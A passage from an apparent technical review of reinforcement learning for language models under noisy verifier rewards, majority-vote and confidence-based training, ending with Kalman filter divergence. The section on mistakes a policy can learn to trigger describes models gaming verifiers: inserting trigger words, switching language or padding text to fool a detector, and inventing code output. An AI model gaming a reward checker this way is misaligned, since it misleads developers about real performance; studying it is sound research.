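| AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52% | 59.21% | 6.69 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90% | 73.20% | 2.30 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98% | 68.50% | 4.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61% | 74.88% | 2.27 |

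On code, accuracy rose from 9.01% to 10.50% for one policy and from 8.55% to 8.68% for the other. The corrected run also did better in all 16 further comparisons with artificial random mistakes. The benefit of rescaling is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though each setting had only one run.

Whether the benefit comes from knowing the error rates is less clear. For AceMath, the correction has nearly the same effect as lowering the penalty β from 0.01 to 0.006, and the experiments don't include an uncorrected run at β = 0.006. With artificial mistakes at FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, the corrected Llama model reached 71.04%, compared with 65.69% for clean rewards. Removing noise can't by itself explain a better result than clean rewards gave. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but a clean run with a poorly chosen penalty or step size would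 produce the same pattern.

The results also depend on ratio clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, which the main runs did not use. In a 50-step test with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, standard clipping raised uncorrected accuracy from 51.30% to 56.95%. With the correction, accuracy was 58.01% without clipping and 60.95% with it. The correction therefore helped in both cases, but clipping alone gave most of the gain that the correction gave alone.

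### Correcting the spread as well

El Mansouri and colleagues show algebraically that, in standard GRPO, dividing by the spread cancels the constant 1/J except for its sign. The backward correction alone should therefore change accuracy very little. When they applied it, accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and rose from 72.37% to 73.13% with the other. They present the fall as evidence that correcting the mean without the spread does harm, but the 3.65-point drop may only reflect variation between runs. That drop is larger than either gain for Qwen3-0.6B in the table above.

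The full method for GRPO estimates how spread out the rewards would be without the verifier's mistakes. It subtracts the variance that random mistakes should add, then divides by the square root of what remains. Accuracy rose to 79.12% and 75.18%.

With five answers per prompt, this estimate is very unstable. For the Llama3.1-8B-ORM rates, a group with two accepted answers gets an estimated true variance of 0.52, although right-or-wrong rewards can't have a variance above 0.25. A group with four accepted answers gets −0.15. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive floor and divides by its square root, which makes the advantages very large. With a floor of 0.01, the one rejected answer in that group would get an advantage of −17, compared with −2 in ordinary GRPO. When the estimate is negative, the advantages therefore depend heavily on the choice of floor.

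### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training without any correction. They model how the share w of wrong answers to a prompt changes under GRPO. With one typical right answer and one typical wrong one,

rate of change of w = −η (J/s) [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the spread of the observed rewards. If J is positive, w shrinks toward zero. If J is negative, w grows toward 1, and at J = 0 there is no systematic change. Noise should therefore affect the rate of learning but not its outcome, as long as J stays positive. At J = 0.5, reaching the same accuracy should take roughly twice as many steps.

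The experiments used Python problems and a model with 3 billion parameters, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | FP | FN | Solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

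Results change sharply around J = 0. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, which shows why a sign error in an estimated J is so dangerous.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. The equation explains this for the early part of training. At a success rate of 12.8%, s is 0.44 with false positives and 0.19 with false negatives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives. A backward correction multiplies the rewards by 3.3 in both cases, so it can't remove the difference. The theory predicts the reverse order late in training, but these runs may have been too short to show it.

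These experiments were also too short to test whether noisy runs eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether sampling more answers per prompt on GSM8K would close the gap. The gap in validation accuracy persisted even after a substantial increase in sampling. This doesn't refute the equation, because sampling more answers per prompt isn't the same as training for more steps, but it is some evidence against using more computation to compensate for a poor verifier.

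Rad and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward the reference model. A smaller J puts that point closer to the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite this effect, the fixed training budget and the lack of clipping as reasons why noise lowered final accuracy in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues.

The KL balance alone seems too weak to explain those losses. At the optimum, right answers gain a factor of exp(J/β) relative to wrong ones. With β = 0.01 and J = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a success rate of 1% to 99.6%. But under that much noise, Qwen3-0.6B reached only 48.38% on GSM8K, versus 74.33% with clean rewards. The limited budget and the sharing of parameters across all prompts probably matter more.

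### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A verifier can also err because its answer key is wrong. Earlier work reported that training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on correct ones on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those labels, which were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that about 16% were correct. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct labels and no better than when they rewarded only the answer's format.

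They then mixed wrong and correct labels equally and tried the forward correction with the true error rates, which removed estimation error. The correction still didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. All the methods they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

This is because J differs between prompts. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, a favorite wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the label is correct, J is 1. If the label is the favorite wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 0.5/0.7 = 71% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.71. Over an equal mix of the two kinds of prompts, J averages 0.14. A backward correction based on that average would multiply every advantage by 7. Even though the average is correct, this would make the update worse on the half of the prompts with wrong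 labels, because it would push the policy harder toward its favorite wrong answer.

The reward also gave a false impression of progress. The policy's average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give the answers that the wrong labels marked as correct. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which easy rewards reinforce existing mistakes and reduce exploration. Average policy entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, was 9% lower with wrong labels.

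*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the policy can generate an answer that agrees with it. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on random numbers as labels pushed accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, although by this reasoning such labels should have been nearly harmless. GRPO's weighting may partly explain this. In their groups of 16, a single chance match gets an advantage of 3.9, so even rare matches can have a strong effect.

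Human mistakes caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five large models, training on the original labels instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did significantly worse than it did without the forward correction.

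### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added different mistakes to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model for 500 steps. With clean rewards, both improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Added mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
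| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejecting right answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepting answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

A measurement of J before training would have been misleading. The verifier that rejected English had a false negative rate close to 1 at the start, so J was close to 0, but both models learned to avoid the rejections. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. In contrast, false positives could cause complete collapse even when they were very rare at the start.

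A simple case shows why correction fails here. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain keyword, which appears in 5% of the policy's wrong answers. FP is 0.05 and J is 0.95, so the backward correction raises the rewards by only 5%. If the policy then learns to use the keyword in every answer, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0. The old estimate is now wrong, but updating it doesn't help, because every advantage in the group is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

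The two keywords had different effects because the policy behaved differently when it used them. With "Certainly", it added a friendly opening to mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Frequent triggers tend to cause collapse if their conditional advantage is negative and a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers usually die out if it is negative, but can spread along with the right answers if it is positive. Computing conditional advantage requires trusted marks for a sample of answers, not just an error rate.

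The final results were worse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start. This was probably because its rewards pushed the policy toward consistently over- or underestimating.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten turned the plateaus into slower learning. With the "python" trigger, this only slightly delayed the collapse, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. The faulty verifier's logged reward would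 look perfect with or without those steps.

### A mild case from real test suites

Lasting false positives don't always lead to collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two test suites for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The original suite has about three tests per task and accepts certain wrong programs every time. The stricter suite has about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each suite, with five runs of 400 steps.

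The leaky suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks scored with the stricter tests, the model trained on the leaky suite was only 0.20 points worse, with a preregistered upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Part of the inflation came from disagreements between the suites, but an audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives found that about 48% were wrong code.

The policy apparently didn't learn to exploit the flaw. The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so they shared no trick that would have worked across tasks. A bug that passes one task's three tests is rewarded only on that task, so training reinforces it less often than a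 keyword that the verifier wrongly accepts on every prompt.

Two other small models gave similar main results. These findings don't rule out exploitation by larger models or in longer runs, but they show that a reward can be visibly inflated without much harm. Zhang could also predict which tasks would have the problem by sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model and running both test suites on them. The resulting leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded in training. This score identifies the tasks whose tests need repair, which a global error rate cannot do.

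### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes most of these conflicting results to the structure of the mistakes. Random mistakes mainly slow learning. Mistakes tied to particular prompts, which the policy can't turn into a general trick, reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Within each type, the rate of mistakes still affects how much harm they do, but a single J doesn't distinguish between the three types.

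Even when mistakes are random, J leaves out important details. One study in the survey flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, which gives J = 0.4 and should only slow learning, yet a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed. In another, flipping the rewards of whole groups together lowered scores by less than 2 points at rates of up to 15%, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong normally provides no training signal, but individual flips can create a false contrast between its answers.

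The type of verifier gives some indication of the risk, but developers still have to measure the direction of its errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges more often accept wrong ones. In one of the surveyed experiments, a judge approved generic openings, and "Thought Process:" came to make up 94.26% of the policy's outputs. But AceMath, which is also a learned model, errs mostly by rejecting right answers.

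Rechecking individual answers can help where a global correction can't. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct. TinyV, a method from the same work, sends the rule-based checker's rejections to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and changes the reward if that model accepts the answer. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. TinyV restores rewards to specific right answers, whereas correcting the average raises every reward, including the mistaken ones. But the second model can also accept wrong answers, and the work doesn't report how often it does.

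None of the surveyed studies tested a backward or forward correction against a false positive that the policy could exploit. Only seven tested any defense against such mistakes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Llama models sometimes behaved very differently, collapsing sooner under random flips in one study and resisting reward hacking in another.

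## Experiments: models that weight training by their own confidence

Correcting a verifier requires outside evidence of how often it errs. When developers don't have this evidence, they sometimes use the model's own confidence instead, so the error estimate comes from the same network that makes the errors.

The idea is older than language models. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier labels new data and then trains on those labels as if they were true. In 2020 Arazo and colleagues linked this practice to confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and grows more confident in them.

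### Four ways to use confidence

Confidence filtering removes the answers a model is least confident in before training on the rest. The model answers a set of questions, the training code ranks the answers by the probability the model gave them, and training continues on a top fraction, such as the top half.

Confidence weighting keeps every example but multiplies its reward or update by a confidence between 0 and 1, so an answer with a confidence of 0.3 counts a third as much as one with 0.9.

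A self-certainty reward makes confidence itself the goal. For an answer of T tokens, it is

(1/T) Σ KL(U‖π_t),

where π_t is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step t, and U gives every token the same probability. The reward is zero for a model with no preference among tokens and grows as its predictions become more concentrated.

With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question several times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy answers 12 in four of eight attempts, 15 in three and 9 in one, each answer of 12 receives a reward of 1 whether or not 12 is right.

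Filtering and weighting only change how much a signal counts, while self-certainty and majority votes replace it with a reward that doesn't depend on the correct answer.

### Five rounds of training on its own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied a simple loop without rewards. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its answers for two passes. They then repeated this with the updated model and the same questions, for five rounds in total. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and ran the loop with three random seeds.

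Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, scoring 70.4% instead of 71.1% (guessing would give 50%). But among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the share of correct answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. On 120 questions, that is 24 mistakes instead of 16. A filter that keeps the most confident answers would select worse material over time, while an accuracy benchmark showed almost no change.

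Overall confidence rose too. The original model averaged 96.3% confidence, which left little room for an increase, so Sumit and colleagues first calibrated it by dividing its raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature lowers confidence. When they kept the temperature at its initial value of about 10.5, average confidence after five rounds exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

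### Why confidence rises

Training on a model's own output doesn't have to raise its confidence. If the training answers y are exact samples from the model's distribution p, the average gradient is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because ∇log p equals ∇p/p and probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Each sampled "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up by 0.2, and each sampled "no" pushes it down by 0.8. On average these cancel, since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

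The standard loop breaks this balance in two places. The first is top-p sampling, a common setting that excludes unlikely tokens. At the value of 0.95 used here, the sampler always picks the top token if its probability is at least 0.95. A model with a 96% probability of "yes" therefore produces "yes" every time. Each sample pushes the score up by 0.04, and the occasional "no" that would have balanced this never appears. The top token reached this threshold for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so top-p sampling had more effect as the model became more confident.

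The other problem is training on the same answer repeatedly. By the second pass, the model has already changed in response to the answer, so that answer is no longer a sample from the current model. Training pulls the model toward the one answer it happened to give. In the extreme case, a model that gives two answers equal probability and fits one sample completely ends up certain of that answer.

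Sumit and colleagues tracked the effect by measuring the entropy of the model's answers. In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, or about 20% per round. With a single pass over the answers, it fell by less than 6% per round. Less training explains only part of this difference, because two passes over half the answers took the same number of steps as the single pass, and entropy fell by 12%. With a single pass and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts.

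That last result and the test of exact sampling alone each come from a single seed. Flat entropy also didn't guarantee calibration, since confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended up 7.3 points too low in the same run.

### What recalibration repairs

Sumit and colleagues then tried to correct the drift without labels. In each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. The next table shows the results for several versions of the loop, each run with three seeds. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

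| Training | Accuracy of the most confident fifth | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | Calibration error, old temperature | Calibration error, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 80.0% | +4.9 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per round | 84.4% | −1.7 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Two exact samples per question | 88.3% | −6.9 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss | 90.8% | −13.2 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
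| Half of the answers from the dataset | 88.1% | −19.0 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

The focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. It improved discrimination to 74.2% but made the model underconfident. Recalibration corrected most of the underconfidence. Together, the two gave better discrimination than the standard loop, with about the same calibration error.

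Recalibration didn't help the standard loop, where even a temperature fitted to labels lowered the error only to 0.089. It also didn't repair discrimination, which was 69.9% afterward. Rescaling all the scores by one number can lower confidence overall, but it can't reveal which of the most confident answers are wrong.

The method needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model, and it assumes that accuracy stays about the same. If accuracy fell from 57% to 40%, matching the old entropy would still keep average confidence near 57%, so the model would be badly overconfident even though its temperature seemed up to date.

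Sumit and colleagues tested confidence filtering with only one seed and one selection rule. Training on the more confident half of the answers left confidence 4.6 points too high, whereas training on a random half left it 0.3 points too low. Accuracy and discrimination were about the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse, but in their setting a fixed base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt, which keeps the filter from drifting along with the model being trained.

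### Where majority votes lead

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the effect of majority-vote rewards. Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and a KL penalty of strength β limits movement away from the current policy. The best policy for that round of votes raises the probability to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 64% after one full update and 99% after five. Real updates move in the same direction but go only part of the way. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the policy's most likely answer.

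The vote works like a perfect verifier when the majority answer is right. If the majority answer is wrong, the vote rejects every right answer and J is negative, as with wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes.

Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the answer key, can hide this problem at first. Suppose a policy gives its most common answer, which is wrong, 30% of the time, various other wrong answers 60% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. The other wrong answers correctly receive zero reward, so reward accuracy is 60%, even though every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Now suppose 40% of prompts are like this and the majority answer is right on the rest. Overall reward accuracy starts at 84%. As the policy concentrates on its most common answers, reward accuracy falls to 60% and the vote reward rises to its maximum, although the majority answers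 haven't changed.

*TRUER* (2026) found hidden errors in a run that did not collapse. When a Qwen math model trained on its own votes on MATH-500, reward accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.67% to 94.21%. But near the end of training, 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

### Early gains and later collapse

Training on majority votes can work well for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared it with training on true labels over 20 steps. Accuracy on the training problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points through step 15. The errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions, so their sum grew only as the square root of the number of terms, while the useful gradients mostly added up. At step 20, the accumulated error was about a quarter of the size of the accumulated signal.

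Two measures were already getting worse. The gap between the vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when training used true labels. The share of answers in a readable format fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

He and colleagues ran training for much longer, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell, as in the majority-vote run from Gupta and Joshi's survey. Tuning the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts changed when the decline began but almost never prevented it. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

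Other confidence rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favored short answers, because each additional token lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass over the problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got worse results with self-certainty. Training with it collapsed in every setting they tried. Run length may explain part of the difference. In the experiments of He and colleagues, one pass took about 270 steps, after separate tuning for each reward, while some of Rahman and colleagues' runs lasted more than 500. In one of these, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with majority voting improved on science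 questions, then collapsed after step 500 as it converged on a single output.

### The starting model

In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, only the Qwen models specialized in mathematics made lasting gains from majority voting. To test whether earlier training explained why Llama models did not, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. It then improved under majority voting. A version whose second stage contained only final solutions did not improve, although it had trained on the same 52 billion tokens. Prior ability therefore seems to depend on whether a model has learned to reason its way to answers, as well as on how much mathematics it has seen.

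He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding answers to which it assigned high probability. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in its original top answer.

Over 600 steps, training on up to 128 problems was stable, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In one test, scores on other benchmarks improved even though nearly all the majority answers on the 32 training problems were wrong.

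Training on a small set can still reduce accuracy on the problems in that set, however. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems on which the model's majority answers were almost always wrong. Agreement between the model's attempts approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Taking more votes per problem made training steadier in other tests, but it can't help here, because it only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably.

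Stronger models do better. *Dual Consensus* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 14,000 problems. Plain majority voting reached 78.3% on MATH-500, and the paper's own two-stage vote reached 79.2%, about as good as training on true labels. *CoRE* (2026) combines votes with confidence and the structure of agreement between answers, so it can choose the answer of a smaller but more coherent group. Across 42 pairs of models and benchmarks, it improved accuracy by 21.7 points, versus 20.4 for plain voting, and it reached plain voting's final accuracy in less than half the steps. Both refinements add little accuracy on average, so most of the benefit came from what the starting models could already do.

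He et al. propose testing whether a model is suited to reinforcement learning by measuring how long it takes to collapse. Among seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true labels. The test requires an answer key, because collapse is defined as reward accuracy below 1%, although the paper describes the test as needing no labels. Without an answer key, a developer would see only the vote reward rising.

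### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can distort the confidence that these methods depend on. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. Giving A a probability of 60% earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but giving it 100% earns 0.6, the maximum. Ordinary supervised training would settle at 60%, because it matches the frequencies in the data.

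*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared the two kinds of training and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All three started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same data.

| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 80.6% | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 87.9% | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 80.9% | 0.135 |
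| DPO | 81.3% | 78.5% | 0.117 |

Compared with the starting model, both GRPO and DPO lowered calibration error, and only DPO weakened discrimination, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both degraded confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much damage that earlier training did. Supervised training removed most of the calibration error, whereas more reinforcement learning left most of it in place.

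The starting model's confidence was also usually close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. It did so for 25% of trivia questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 31% at 0.9. After supervised training, those shares were 2% and 84%. A training weight built from the original confidence would therefore act much like a filter, with few intermediate values.

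### Confidence as a weight

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, report some of the largest gains from weighting. One model writes questions, checks them, answers them and grades the answers. The weight of an answer in the update is

w = v × c_V × c_J, limited to the range from 0.1 to 1,

where v is the question's quality score, and c_V and c_J are the model's confidence when checking the question and grading the answer. In one of their examples, a tank of 240 liters fills at 12 liters a minute and leaks 4. The model answers 20 minutes when the truth is 30, and its own grade is a doubtful 0.55. With v = 0.51, c_V = 0.62 and c_J = 0.31, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. A sound answer to another question gets 0.67, so the mistake counts about a seventh as much.

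The next table shows average scores before and after 100 to 260 steps of training.

| Starting model | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.6 → 86.5 | 53.6 → 79.6 | 44.1 → 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 → 62.5 | 49.5 → 54.6 | 69.5 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.3 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 81.4 | 54.0 → 54.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1 → 86.8 | 74.8 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 75.1 |

GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, graded the answers on general reasoning and mathematics, while automatic tests graded the code. The smallest model scored 82.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 30% and nearly matching a model seven times its size. This jump is hard to believe, and lenient grading may explain some of it. The gains on code, which ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 points, are more trustworthy but may understate the method's value, because Wei and colleagues designed it for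 tasks without a reliable verifier.

Removing the confidence weights lowered the smallest model's mathematics average from 79.6 to 69.3, so weighting apparently contributed about 10 of the 26 points gained. The same language model graded both versions, which makes the comparison fairer, but grading mistakes could still affect it.

The meaning of the confidence score is less clear. For each token, it is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.9 nats, so an even choice between two tokens, with an entropy of only 0.69 nats, still counts as 94% confidence. An average of 0.31, as in the tank example, would require thousands of about equally likely tokens at each step, which ordinary text doesn't have. With this formula, most real confidences would be close to 1, and the quality score v would determine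 much of the weight.

Wei and colleagues also report that Llama's mathematics scores peaked after 40 to 60 steps and then partly declined, typically by 5 to 15 points. They attribute the decline to confident but wrong grades, which weighting can't reduce.

### Confidence combined with true labels

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence only to scale a reward based on true answers. Confidence, s, is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A right answer gets a reward of s and a wrong one gets −s, so confident mistakes are penalized the most.

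With this reward alone, training collapsed within a few steps even though every label was correct. This happened because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.3. Their rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. The last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get. The policy learned to give wrong answers with very low confidence.

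The remedy limits rewards to between 0.8 and 1 for right answers and between −1 and −0.8 for wrong ones, so lowering confidence below 0.8 brings no further benefit. With this limit, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 63.1% for ordinary GRPO, and 79.2% on GSM8K, compared with 78.4%. A larger model gained 0.9 and 3.0 points. These gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. But confidence could now change a reward by at most a fifth, and the true label always determined its sign.

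### Trust that recovers

Weights can also depend on signs of trouble in the learning process. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, track how much the policy drifts, how consistently it chooses the same actions and how much its entropy varies. A clustering method turns these measurements into a trust weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies each experience's contribution to the update. The weight changes more slowly than the policy, so brief noise has little effect on it.

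When the rewards were misleading early in training, trust fell, then recovered once reliable rewards returned. Under sustained corruption, trust settled at a lower level without reaching zero, and under unbiased noise it stayed moderate to high. This behavior is better than that of a filter that permanently discards whatever once looked unreliable.

The effect on performance varied. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 30% of rewards corrupted, the average return rose from 805 to 854, which was less than the variation between seeds. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When corruption affected only certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. None of these tests involved language models.

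In a separate experiment, a handwritten-digit classifier learned from systematically wrong labels for the first 30% of training and from correct ones afterward. Its accuracy recovered to about 98%, but the entropy of its predictions stayed low. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage from the early labels. But low entropy is also normal for a model that is right 98% of the time, so testing this interpretation would require a comparison with a model trained only on correct labels.

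The trust weight treats consistent learning as a sign of reliable feedback. A policy that is converging on a wrong majority answer also drifts little, repeats its choices and has stable entropy, so this method might give its feedback full weight. In the robot experiments, trust recovered once the environment supplied correct rewards again, but a model that supplies its own rewards has no such source.

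## Case reports from navigation, flight control and AI developers

By the 1960s, engineers in navigation and flight control were building systems that weight information by its estimated error. Some failed in ways that training can also fail. Their failures are easier to confirm than those of a model that trains on its own confidence, because a radar track or a wrecked aircraft is evidence from outside the system. But engineers write up the failures they notice and rarely count the systems that worked, so their reports are much better evidence of how a failure happens than of how often it does.

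### Kalman filters that ignore new measurements

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, mentions its use for tracking missiles and planes and for determining the orbits of spacecraft. In one dimension, the filter stores an estimate x and a variance P for the error of that estimate. When a measurement z with noise variance R arrives, the filter computes

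K = P / (P + R),

x ← x + K(z − x),

P ← (1 − K)P.

The gain K is the weight on the new measurement. It equals the ideal shrinkage weight for combining two unbiased sources, the old estimate and the measurement. Because the target may move between measurements, the filter also adds a constant Q, the process noise, to P at every step.

Suppose the designer believes the target never moves and sets Q to zero. If nothing is known at the start, the first measurement gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and the 100th 0.01. The estimate is then the plain average of all measurements, which is ideal for a target that stands still. But P depends only on R and the number of measurements, not on their values, so the 100th measurement gets a weight of 0.01 however far the target has drifted.

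If the target moves 0.1 meters per step and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 meter, the estimate is about 5 meters behind after 100 measurements, while the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. After 1,000 measurements, the estimate is 50 meters behind and the filter reports 0.03 meters. Engineers call this divergence. The reported uncertainty keeps falling as the real error grows, so the filter appears to be improving to anyone who watches only its own variance.

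Schlee and colleagues described the problem in 1967. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived an equation for the actual error of a filter built on a wrong model, and conditions under which this error stays bounded. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, distinguished true divergence, in which the error grows without limit, from apparent divergence, in which it levels off far above the filter's own estimate of it.

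The standard remedy is to add process noise, which stops the gain from falling to zero. The next table shows where the example settles after many steps.

| Process noise Q | Weight on each new measurement | Distance behind the drifting target, m | Reported standard deviation, m | Actual standard deviation if the target stands still, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls to 0 | grows without limit | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
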